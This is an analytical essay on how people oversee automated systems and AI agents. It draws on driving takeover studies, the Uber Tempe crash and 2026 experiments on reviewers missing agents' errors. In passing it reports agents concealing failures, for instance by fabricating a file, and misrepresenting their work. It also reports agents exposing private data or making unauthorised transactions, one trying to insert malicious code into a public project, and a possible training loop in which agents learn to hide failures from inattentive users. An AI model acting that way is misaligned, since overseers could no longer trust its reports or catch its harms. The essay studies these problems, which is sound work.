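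| Her policy | When the aid is right (930 cases) | When it is wrong (70 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the aid | 930 | 0 | 930 |
| Always use her own judgment | 698 | 52 | 750 |
| Follow it half the time, at random | 814 | 26 | 840 |
| Follow it only when it is right | 930 | 52 | 982 |

The person who follows the aid at random relies on it too much in some cases and too little in others. She accepts 35 of its 70 wrong answers and replaces 116 of its right ones with mistakes of her own. Urging her to be more sceptical would make her accept fewer wrong answers but also replace more right ones with mistakes. An override helps only if she uses it more often when the machine is wrong than when it is right, so a user who frequently overrules her agent doesn't necessarily have more control over it.

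Zhang and colleagues found that the average benefit of an aid can be small. Thirty-six university students in Taiwan sorted shapes into circles and ellipses, either alone or with suggestions from an on-screen avatar that was right 82% or 50% of the time. Correct suggestions did not generally make the students' decisions more efficient than when they worked alone, although the more reliable aid helped with difficult shapes. Wrong suggestions slowed the students down.

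The researchers excluded four of the 36 students (11%) because they got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the more reliable avatar was wrong, which the researchers took as a sign that they weren't engaging with the task. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of efficiency, but an override right has to work for people who go along with a machine's wrong answers. Without these students, the results probably understate how often people follow bad advice.

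The same paper's review of earlier work includes an estimate that an aid can become worse than none when its reliability falls below 70 to 75%. Skitka's figures give a similar threshold of about 80%, at which the losses from the aid's failures would have cancelled its benefits if her students had behaved the same way whatever its reliability. Many of today's agents are more reliable than that on routine work but less reliable on difficult work, so users who rely on them equally for both would do better on routine tasks than they would without an agent, but worse on difficult ones.

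AI agents are probably harder to check than any of these aids, because an agent usually supplies its user with both the advice and the evidence for it. The students in Skitka's simulation had gauges that were always right and did not depend on the aid, and the spacecraft students could look up the tank levels themselves. An agent can also justify its suggestions in fluent prose, which the avatar in Zhang's experiment never had to do. If the invoice agent has taken the new bank details from a forged email, it will cite that email in its explanation, and the owner can read the explanation carefully without finding anything wrong. To check the payment, she needs a source that the agent didn't give her, such as the supplier's phone number on last year's contract.

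## Taking over in time, and keeping the skill to do it

A user who has noticed that her agent is wrong still has to take over from it. A takeover is the return of control from an automated system to a person, and researchers have timed it most carefully in cars. Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway when the lane markings run out. The driver has to notice the warning, look at the road, understand what is wrong, choose between braking and steering, get her hands and feet to the controls and use them, and then settle the car back into steady travel. All of this has to fit into a time budget, which runs from the first sign of trouble to the moment when it is too late:

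notice + look + understand + choose + act + regain stable control ≤ time budget

A driver who gets every step right but runs over the budget still crashes.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured the time from the warning or hazard to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The 520 average times for different groups and conditions had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

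Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, averaging 3.95 seconds in situations of low urgency and 2.25 in highly urgent ones. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers with three seconds available took 1.14 on average, and drivers with six took 2.69, so they used about half of the extra time. They probably used it well, since drivers who aren't rushed check their mirrors and adjust their position before taking over. Several studies found that drivers under time pressure responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard.

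Holding a phone or tablet added an average of 1.33 seconds to drivers' takeover time in comparisons within the same study. A statistical model that adjusted for other differences estimated a smaller increase, from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds in a typical urgent case. Looking at a screen the driver didn't have to hold added only about 0.3 seconds, which suggests that much of the delay comes from freeing the hands.

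People were also one second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment. Most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, which gave them practice, but a driver on a real road may not have taken over in an emergency for a year, or ever. She would therefore probably take longer than the published averages.

Averages also don't show how many drivers are slow, and slow drivers are the most likely to crash. Suppose that takeover times average 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation half that size and the long tail of slow responses usual for reaction times (a lognormal distribution). If drivers had six seconds to take over, about 3% would be too late. If holding a phone added 1.33 seconds to the average and the spread grew in proportion, about 14% would be too late, although the average driver would still have two seconds to spare. The real figures could be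 worse, because the reported averages left out participants who never reacted. Nearly all the studies also took place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

Warnings speed up takeovers, but it is unclear by how much. Zhang's team found that drivers took over 0.58 seconds faster with a takeover request than without one, while a newer *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, covering 51 studies, put the reduction in takeover time at 64.7%. The type of warning seems to matter too. In the few studies that compared them, drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request. This is discouraging for users' ability to override AI agents, whose notices are often silent text in a window the user isn't looking at.

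None of these times includes the last step in the budget. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which people had to avoid an obstacle. Those who took over from automatic steering swerved further off course and came closer to a collision than those who had been steering all along.

### Looking without being ready to act

Some drivers watch a hazard approach and do nothing. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) asked 106 people to supervise highly reliable automation while driving on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front pulled out of the lane, revealing an obstacle. Of the 76 drivers in two of the three experiments, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

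Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went back over the videos of those 76 drivers. The obstacle, a garbage bag or an inflatable car, came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the lead car, and reappeared about three seconds before impact. The researchers had told all the drivers beforehand that the automation couldn't handle objects in the lane and that they would have to step in, and 60 of the drivers had received classroom training. Drivers who looked away too long got reminders. In the last two seconds, all but one of the drivers were watching the road, yet a third of those who crashed never touched the steering wheel.

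Making drivers keep their hands on the wheel didn't reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 who had to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. What drivers expected of the car did make a difference. Almost all of those who crashed (95%) said afterwards that they had thought the car would act. All 21 were among the 46 drivers, from both groups, who reported high trust in the automation to handle the situation.

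The drivers rated their trust after the event, so those who had hit the obstacle had a reason to say they were relying on the car. Some may also have assumed that the experimenters wouldn't let them crash. But high-trust drivers did start steering later, typically 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers.

These drivers had noticed the obstacle, and most probably knew what it was, but they hadn't understood that avoiding it was up to them. A programmer can fail in the same way when she sees her agent start to delete old backups. She understands what it is doing but assumes it has checked that newer copies exist, so she waits to see what it does next. To be ready to act, she has to believe that the agent won't stop by itself.

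Similar crashes happen on public roads. The NTSB investigated one on Interstate 95 in which a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at 72.4 miles an hour. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered before the impact, and two people in other cars died.

Many drivers do better than this because they take over before anything has gone wrong. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) draws on interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. They often described switching the automation off because they expected it to fail, for example in bad weather, heavy traffic or unusual road layouts. The interviewees came from online Tesla communities and could describe only the dangers they had noticed. Even so, taking over early avoids the time budget. An agent's user can also take over before a risky step, such as a change to a live customer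 database, but only if she knows which steps are risky and when the agent is about to reach them.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo travelling at about 45 miles an hour, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and cameras:

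| Seconds before impact | The automated system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
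| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The system had nearly six seconds' notice, but each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to expect them.

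The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the console, where it streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down there for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. In Zhang's review, drivers who got no warning took 2.4 seconds on average, so an attentive operator would have had a good chance of responding in time, but with little time to spare.

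The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help anyone. Even the fastest group average takeover time in Zhang's review was 0.69 seconds. Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, and it expected the operator to take over during that second if the danger was real. But the system didn't signal to her that the second had begun. It was also designed not to brake hard if that could only make a collision less severe, not prevent it.

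Uber had removed two protections that might have made up for an inattentive operator. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Until the autumn of 2017, each car had carried a second employee. After a new tablet made it easier to log events, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Uber had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely checked the video.

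NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and the company's poor oversight and risk assessment as contributing causes. That order fairly describes the final minute, but the company had more influence over how much depended on the operator. After the crash, the company kept Volvo's braking on, dropped the one-second delay, put a second person back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention as they drove.

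The system could have alerted the operator earlier only if it had detected that something was wrong. An alert when it first detected the woman would have given the operator 3.5 seconds to start braking hard, but at that point it had classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path. AI agents have the same weakness. If an agent has accepted a forged invoice as genuine, the forgery won't trigger a warning to its user.

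### How long an agent's user has

A driver's budget is nearly always a few seconds. An agent's user may have no time at all or several weeks, depending on whether the action can be undone and when she hears about it. These examples use invented figures:

| What the agent does | When the harm becomes permanent | When the user finds out | Time left to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails a confidential file to the wrong person | Within a minute | That evening | None |
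| Deletes files that a backup keeps for 30 days | After 30 days | That evening | More than 29 days |
| Pays a forged invoice that the bank can recall for one day | After one day | Three weeks later | None |
| Asks before paying the invoice | Not until she answers | At once | As long as she likes |

With the email, the user's reaction time doesn't matter, because the agent has finished before any notice reaches her. Mitchell and colleagues list real examples of similar actions by agents, including making private data public and carrying out unauthorised transactions. A faster stop button wouldn't help in these cases. The user can prevent the harm only beforehand, by refusing a prompt or setting a rule.

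In the third row, the user has thousands of times longer to act on the invoice than any driver has to take over, and she still misses the deadline by almost three weeks. Driving researchers try to save tenths of a second, but when an agent's action is reversible, it matters far more whether the user looks at all while she can still undo it. Undo periods and delays are therefore promising for agents, provided that something draws her attention to the action before the period ends.

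Regaining stable control can also take much longer with an agent than with a car. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database, and a programmer stops it after 4,000 because some addresses look wrong. Stopping it takes a second, but she then has to find out which records have moved, which database is taking new orders, and whether the faulty addresses have already gone to the shipping company. Until she knows, continuing, reversing and waiting could each make things worse. Even having all afternoon won't help her much if she no longer understands how the databases work.

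### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why a supervisor might lack that understanding. She was writing about process plants, where operators watched automatic controllers and took over when something went wrong. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the work they know how to automate, which is mostly the routine part, and leave the operator to monitor the system and deal with whatever it can't handle.
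2. People keep a skill by using it and seeing the results. An operator who only monitors gets little practice, so her skill fades.
3. To take over, she also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment, and someone who has not been controlling it knows less about that.
4. The system usually needs her when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than routine work does.

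Automation therefore leaves people with the hardest cases while making them less prepared to handle them. More reliable automation doesn't solve the problem, because the operator then gets even less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

The argument's first premise needs amending for AI agents. A plant's controller may trip an alarm when it reaches its limits, but an agent often attempts the hard case anyway and reports that it succeeded. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that couldn't complete a task hid the failure, for instance by fabricating a file. The user then gets no practice on easy cases and no signal that a hard one has arrived, which is worse than what Bainbridge described.

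### Losing track and losing skill

The second and third premises describe losses that happen at different speeds. A supervisor can lose track of a situation within minutes and recover by studying it for a while. Skill fades over weeks or years and takes practice to restore.

The evidence that people lose track is strong. Researchers call this being out of the loop. Endsley and Kiris defined it as losing one or more levels of situation awareness, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017). The levels are perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. In Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment, people made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those who had been relying on it decided more slowly than before and were less aware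 of the situation. The loss was smaller when people had still taken some part in the decisions, which suggests that the harm came from receiving decisions passively instead of making them.

Other research supports this. Gouraud and colleagues describe studies in which air traffic controllers who only watched recorded traffic were poor at spotting conflicts between aircraft. In a flight simulator, pilots' minds wandered more when the automation did more and they weren't interacting with it. The automation gave them time to plan ahead, but they tended to think about unrelated things.

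Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested the general pattern in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As automation took over more of a task, people performed better and had less work while it functioned, but they knew less about the situation and performed worse when it failed. These problems were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting the action. AI agents go further, since they usually carry out the action too. The experiments were short, so they show the effects of losing track of a task but not of losing the skill to do it.

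The evidence on skill loss is thinner. The best-known recent study is *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. It compared bowel examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious tissue. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before and in 22.4% in the three months after.

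That is a drop of about a fifth among very experienced doctors, but the researchers did not randomly assign them to work with or without AI, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of it. Forgetting is also an unlikely explanation, because someone who has done thousands of these examinations probably doesn't forget how within three months. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the system to highlight something. The difference doesn't matter to a patient whose doctor misses a growth, but a habit might be quicker to correct.

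Programmers may fail to gain a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a code library they didn't know. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, and those who worked without one averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill they would most need to supervise an agent. The test came straight after a short task, so it doesn't show how the two groups would compare after a year's work. But the result fits Bainbridge's second premise. She also foresaw that the first people to supervise an automated system would have learned the job by doing it, and that their successors might never have that chance.

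### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research on declining skills and critical thinking among people who use AI, and programmers' complaints that supervising coding agents is tedious. One of their sources describes developers as "cognitively distant from the code they must review".

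The claim that oversight degrades the overseer is plausible over a single session. People's minds wander during long monitoring, and repeated prompts teach them to approve without reading. Over months, delegation is the better explanation. Most of the long-term evidence concerns people who hand work to AI, and they would lose practice whether or not they checked the results. Checking might even preserve some skill, especially if users work out their own answer before looking at the agent's. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare people who do a task themselves, people who delegate it and check the results, and people who delegate it without checking. If the people who check keep more of their skill than those who delegate without checking, then delegation is degrading the overseer and oversight is slowing the decline.

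Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but their evidence that people are getting worse is weaker. It includes self-reported declines in concentration and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether people became worse at catching an agent's mistakes.

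They also describe how the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train models on human feedback. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce such plans, and users will then scrutinise the plans even less. Each step is credible, but the authors present the loop as a possibility, and it depends on developers training on approvals without checking the quality of those approvals.

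Even if the overseer really does get worse, this doesn't necessarily lead to more harm, since a reliable enough agent can make up for weaker checking. But the agent's reliability won't help a user who has to do the work without the agent, as the programmer with 4,000 records in one database and 6,000 in the other now does.

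## What people catch when they review an agent's work

Research on cockpits, control rooms and cars suggests that people will miss many of an AI agent's mistakes. Several studies from 2026 measure how many by giving people agent work with a known error and recording whether they catch it.

### One dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which paid testers caught about one in seven dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers, who used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command never ran anything dangerous.

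The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it allowed. The other figures follow from these:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

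These results suggest that people would catch little of what the automated reviewer misses. Testers caught about 5% of the commands the reviewer allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that got past the reviewer were apparently harder for people to spot too. Adding the testers' answers to the reviewer's would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who approve everything without reading also get through prompts faster, so unless the experimenters chose at random when to swap in the dangerous command, these testers may have been more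 likely to see it late, which would explain part of the drop.

### How far the result carries over

The experiment probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work. They were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and knew less about which files mattered. Like the drivers on the test track, they may also have assumed that the experimenters wouldn't let anything bad happen.

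Other features should have made the task easier. People tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. The command was clearly dangerous, and every session contained one. A programmer at work might go months without seeing such a command, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Real users would probably do better than 13.6% when an obvious deletion threatens files they care about, and worse when a harmful command looks routine.

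Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused prompts for harmless commands, so it is hard to tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused about 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code's users do, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one, which would mean some of them were reading the prompts. Anthropic is also promoting its own reviewer in this comparison, and it designed that reviewer to block destructive commands.

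The day after Anthropic published its results, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the reviewer is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. His example was a harmful program presented as a normal step in running a project's tests. People who approve clearly dangerous commands would be unlikely to stop such a program either.

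Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is consistent with its results, because reviewing three important changes a week is very different from answering the fiftieth prompt of a session. But the experiment didn't test infrequent review of high-stakes changes.

### Where checking breaks down

The testers' answers don't show whether they approved the command without looking at it or read it and missed the danger. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did between receiving an agent's work and accepting it.

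Researchers asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to write six short functions with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, had a silent defect on another and failed visibly on the third. Code with a silent defect broke one of the task's requirements but passed the automatic checks that everyone had to run. Code that failed visibly did not pass those checks and came with a comment explaining the problem. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

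In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

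| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28.

By far the most common failure was checking something irrelevant. These participants were paying attention and making an effort, but they reran an example they already had or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In another five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. A reminder to check would have done little for either group.

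In the second round, participants were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better, and the share of tasks in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Between rounds, the researchers showed them the results of their first three solutions, and one participant concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions". People who use agents at work rarely get such feedback, and far fewer than two-thirds of their tasks are likely to start with a defect, so the 51.4% is probably too optimistic for everyday use. Success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the averages depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

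More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This makes sense, because using an agent teaches people how to instruct it, while spotting a missing refund requires knowing what the code should do. The less experienced programmers did worse, but their confidence was not lower to match, so they had little reason to ask for help even though they needed it most.

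Experience with an agent's failures doesn't seem to make people more cautious. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as less serious than did people who had only imagined it, and were more willing to keep delegating. They may have learned that most failures are easy to repair, or people put off by failures may have stopped using agents and so not taken the survey.

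### How long a failure keeps people alert

A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between.

The second figure comes from only six people, and it would have doubled if one more of them had caught the defect. The tasks also differed between the two groups, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Overall, participants caught about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round. The researchers call the result suggestive, which seems right. If a larger study confirmed it, a single success by the agent would undo most of the benefit of a visible failure. The user of an agent that failed visibly once in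 a hundred tasks would then be alert for about one task in a hundred.

### Feeling careful and looking careful

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that people often treat as one. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully a person thinks she checked the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what an observer can see her do, such as opening the code or running a test. Effective oversight is whether she found and fixed the defect. A company can easily collect ratings and activity logs for every task, but it can measure effective oversight only if it knows where the defects are.

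Participants' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they succeeded. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 (79%) of the 43 silent defects they missed. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked better. On average, they rated their thoroughness 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. But the rating was useful mainly for comparing the same person's work across tasks, since people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not measurably check more than others.

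Clicks and keystrokes are poor evidence of oversight because they don't show what a person is thinking about. Someone who asks the agent to "check the code" is active but leaves the judgement to the agent. Someone working out whether a refund should reduce the total may not type anything. Participants spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed a silent defect, compared with 43% when they missed it.

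Time on the task was a better sign of whether participants caught a defect, averaging 10.8 minutes for the defects they fixed and 5.8 for those they missed. Some of the extra time was a result of catching the defect, because participants then had to repair it and test the repair.

The participants also wore eye-tracking glasses, but gaze didn't consistently distinguish caught defects from missed ones. Heart and breathing data from a watch didn't either. People who fixed a defect had moved their eyes less often than those who missed it. But 16 participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and when the researchers compared each person's two attempts, this difference was not reliable. In the same comparison, the difference in how often their eyes came to rest on something reversed direction.

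### Reviewing a finished answer

People who review agents that search the web have similar trouble. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants supervised a web agent on three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer.

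In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. They caught 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread one price, and a flowchart of the plan won't show the mistake.

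The third study tested a new display that marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted and linked it to the evidence. The published percentages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the new display and 13 of 24 with the ordinary one. They found the errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

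The study is too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Confidence may have risen because the researchers marked requirements according to the agent's own account of its work, so participants saw a green tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly reported it had met. In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues studied, about 10% of the failures involved an agent misrepresenting what it had done.

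People may catch more errors if they take part while the agent is working. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) compared an ordinary spreadsheet agent with one that split its work into steps that users could inspect and change. The 16 participants detected errors that, in the researchers' view, a review afterwards would have missed. But taking part in each step uses up some of the time that people hope to save by delegating.

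### How experienced developers review

Outside the laboratory, even skilled people rarely check everything. The interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, which the researchers held in July and August 2025, covered 17 developers, most of whom had at least seven years of programming experience. They seldom watched an agent as it worked and did most of their checking afterwards, with four shortcuts:

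- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Each shortcut can fail in a known way. Agents sometimes depart from their plans, and the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* passed the required checks. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the riskiest shortcut, because people who lack the relevant skill are the least likely to notice a defect. One developer reviewed every line of a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, thought the lines "looked legit", and released it.

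The researchers defend the shortcuts as a necessary response to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That is reasonable for a throwaway demonstration, where several developers gave the agent much more freedom. Some were far stricter with code that would join a larger system, and one said they read and approved every line. The shortcuts cause trouble when a developer misjudges the stakes or the quality of the tests, because nothing then prompts them to look more closely.

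The interviews also show that correcting an agent can create more work for the developer. When a developer asks an agent to fix one mistake, it may change other parts of the code as well, so the developer has to review everything again. Correcting an agent partway through a task can also fail, and one developer said they had to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start over. A developer who spots a small flaw may therefore decide to leave it in.

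Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews relied on people's own accounts of what they do and didn't measure how many mistakes they catch. Most had given their agents fairly small tasks, and larger ones are probably harder to review.

### When a reviewer refuses

Human review sometimes prevents harm. During security tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, an AI agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI's *Incident Report* says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

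The maintainer was better placed to refuse than most agent users are. Maintainers of public projects routinely judge contributions from strangers and expect to turn some down. This one hadn't delegated any work to the agent and wasn't waiting for its result, and so had little to lose by refusing. The small firm's owner, by contrast, was reviewing work she had asked for and wanted finished. The maintainer's refusal is good evidence that a person in the right role can stop an agent, but not of how often people in that role succeed.

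### When approvals become training data

Missed errors could also affect how future agents behave. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which developers reward agents for approvals, so careless approvals train agents that draw even less scrutiny.

In Anthropic's figures, users approve 97% of ordinary prompts, while testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% after 50 prompts. If an agent earned one point for each approval, a dangerous command would earn an average of 0.14 points less than an ordinary one early in a session, but only 0.02 less later on. These figures mix real users with paid testers, so they only illustrate how tired users could give an agent hardly any reason to avoid dangerous commands.

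Training could also change how agents present their work. Suppose an agent can describe the same plan in two ways. One version mentions that the plan will overwrite some old records, and users approve it 80% of the time because some stop to ask about the records. The other leaves this out, and users approve it 95% of the time. The plan is equally risky in both cases, but training on approvals would favour the second version, even if nobody at the company intended this.

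Mitchell and colleagues also describe a worse possibility, in which an agent learns to predict what its user won't inspect and confines its failures to that work. They cite experiments in which agents concealed failures, but those experiments don't show that the agents learned to do this from careless approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues report no observed case of the whole loop. They cite evidence for parts of it, such as findings that users prefer and trust models that flatter them. To observe the whole loop, researchers would have to show that a developer rewarded approvals, that users were checking less carefully, and that the agent's behaviour changed as a result. Outsiders can rarely see how a company uses its records. Anthropic compared flagged sessions with and without its automated reviewer, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis.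 Such records can therefore enter training, but that doesn't mean Anthropic counts an approval as a success.

Developers can weaken the loop by checking approvals against independent measures of how well people oversee the agent, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. They could also rely more on feedback from other AI models, though this would reduce the influence of careful refusals as well as careless approvals.

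## Designs that keep the person engaged

Telling people to be careful does little, as the early vigilance experiments and Skitka's test of "Verify" labels showed. Several designs instead change the work so that a person must think before continuing, or finds out when she has stopped thinking. Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty designs for keeping an AI agent's overseer effective, drawing on research in human-computer interaction, cognitive science and human factors.

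### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing makes people think for themselves before they can accept a machine's answer. Doctors and pilots used checklists and pauses for this purpose before Buçinca and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. It is meant to help people detect and understand problems when they are at the screen but would otherwise take the answer on trust.

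The researchers showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. With forcing, participants had to choose for themselves, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. Among the 199 people analyzed, the three kinds of forcing did about equally well.

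| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | (no advice given) | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. It reduced the share of people who followed the wrong advice by 0.36 standard deviations. But people with no AI still did much better on those questions, and forcing made no real difference to the overall score. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that when it was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, so forcing probably also led people to reject some good advice.

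Participants did best against wrong advice with the designs they liked and trusted least. The average ratings were close, though. When asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, people gave forcing 3.62 and the immediate suggestion 3.78, a difference that could easily be chance. People who enjoy hard thinking disliked forcing most clearly, yet benefited most from it. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, forcing raised their success against wrong advice from 2% to 11%. Other people's success rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to choose the one that protects its customers less.

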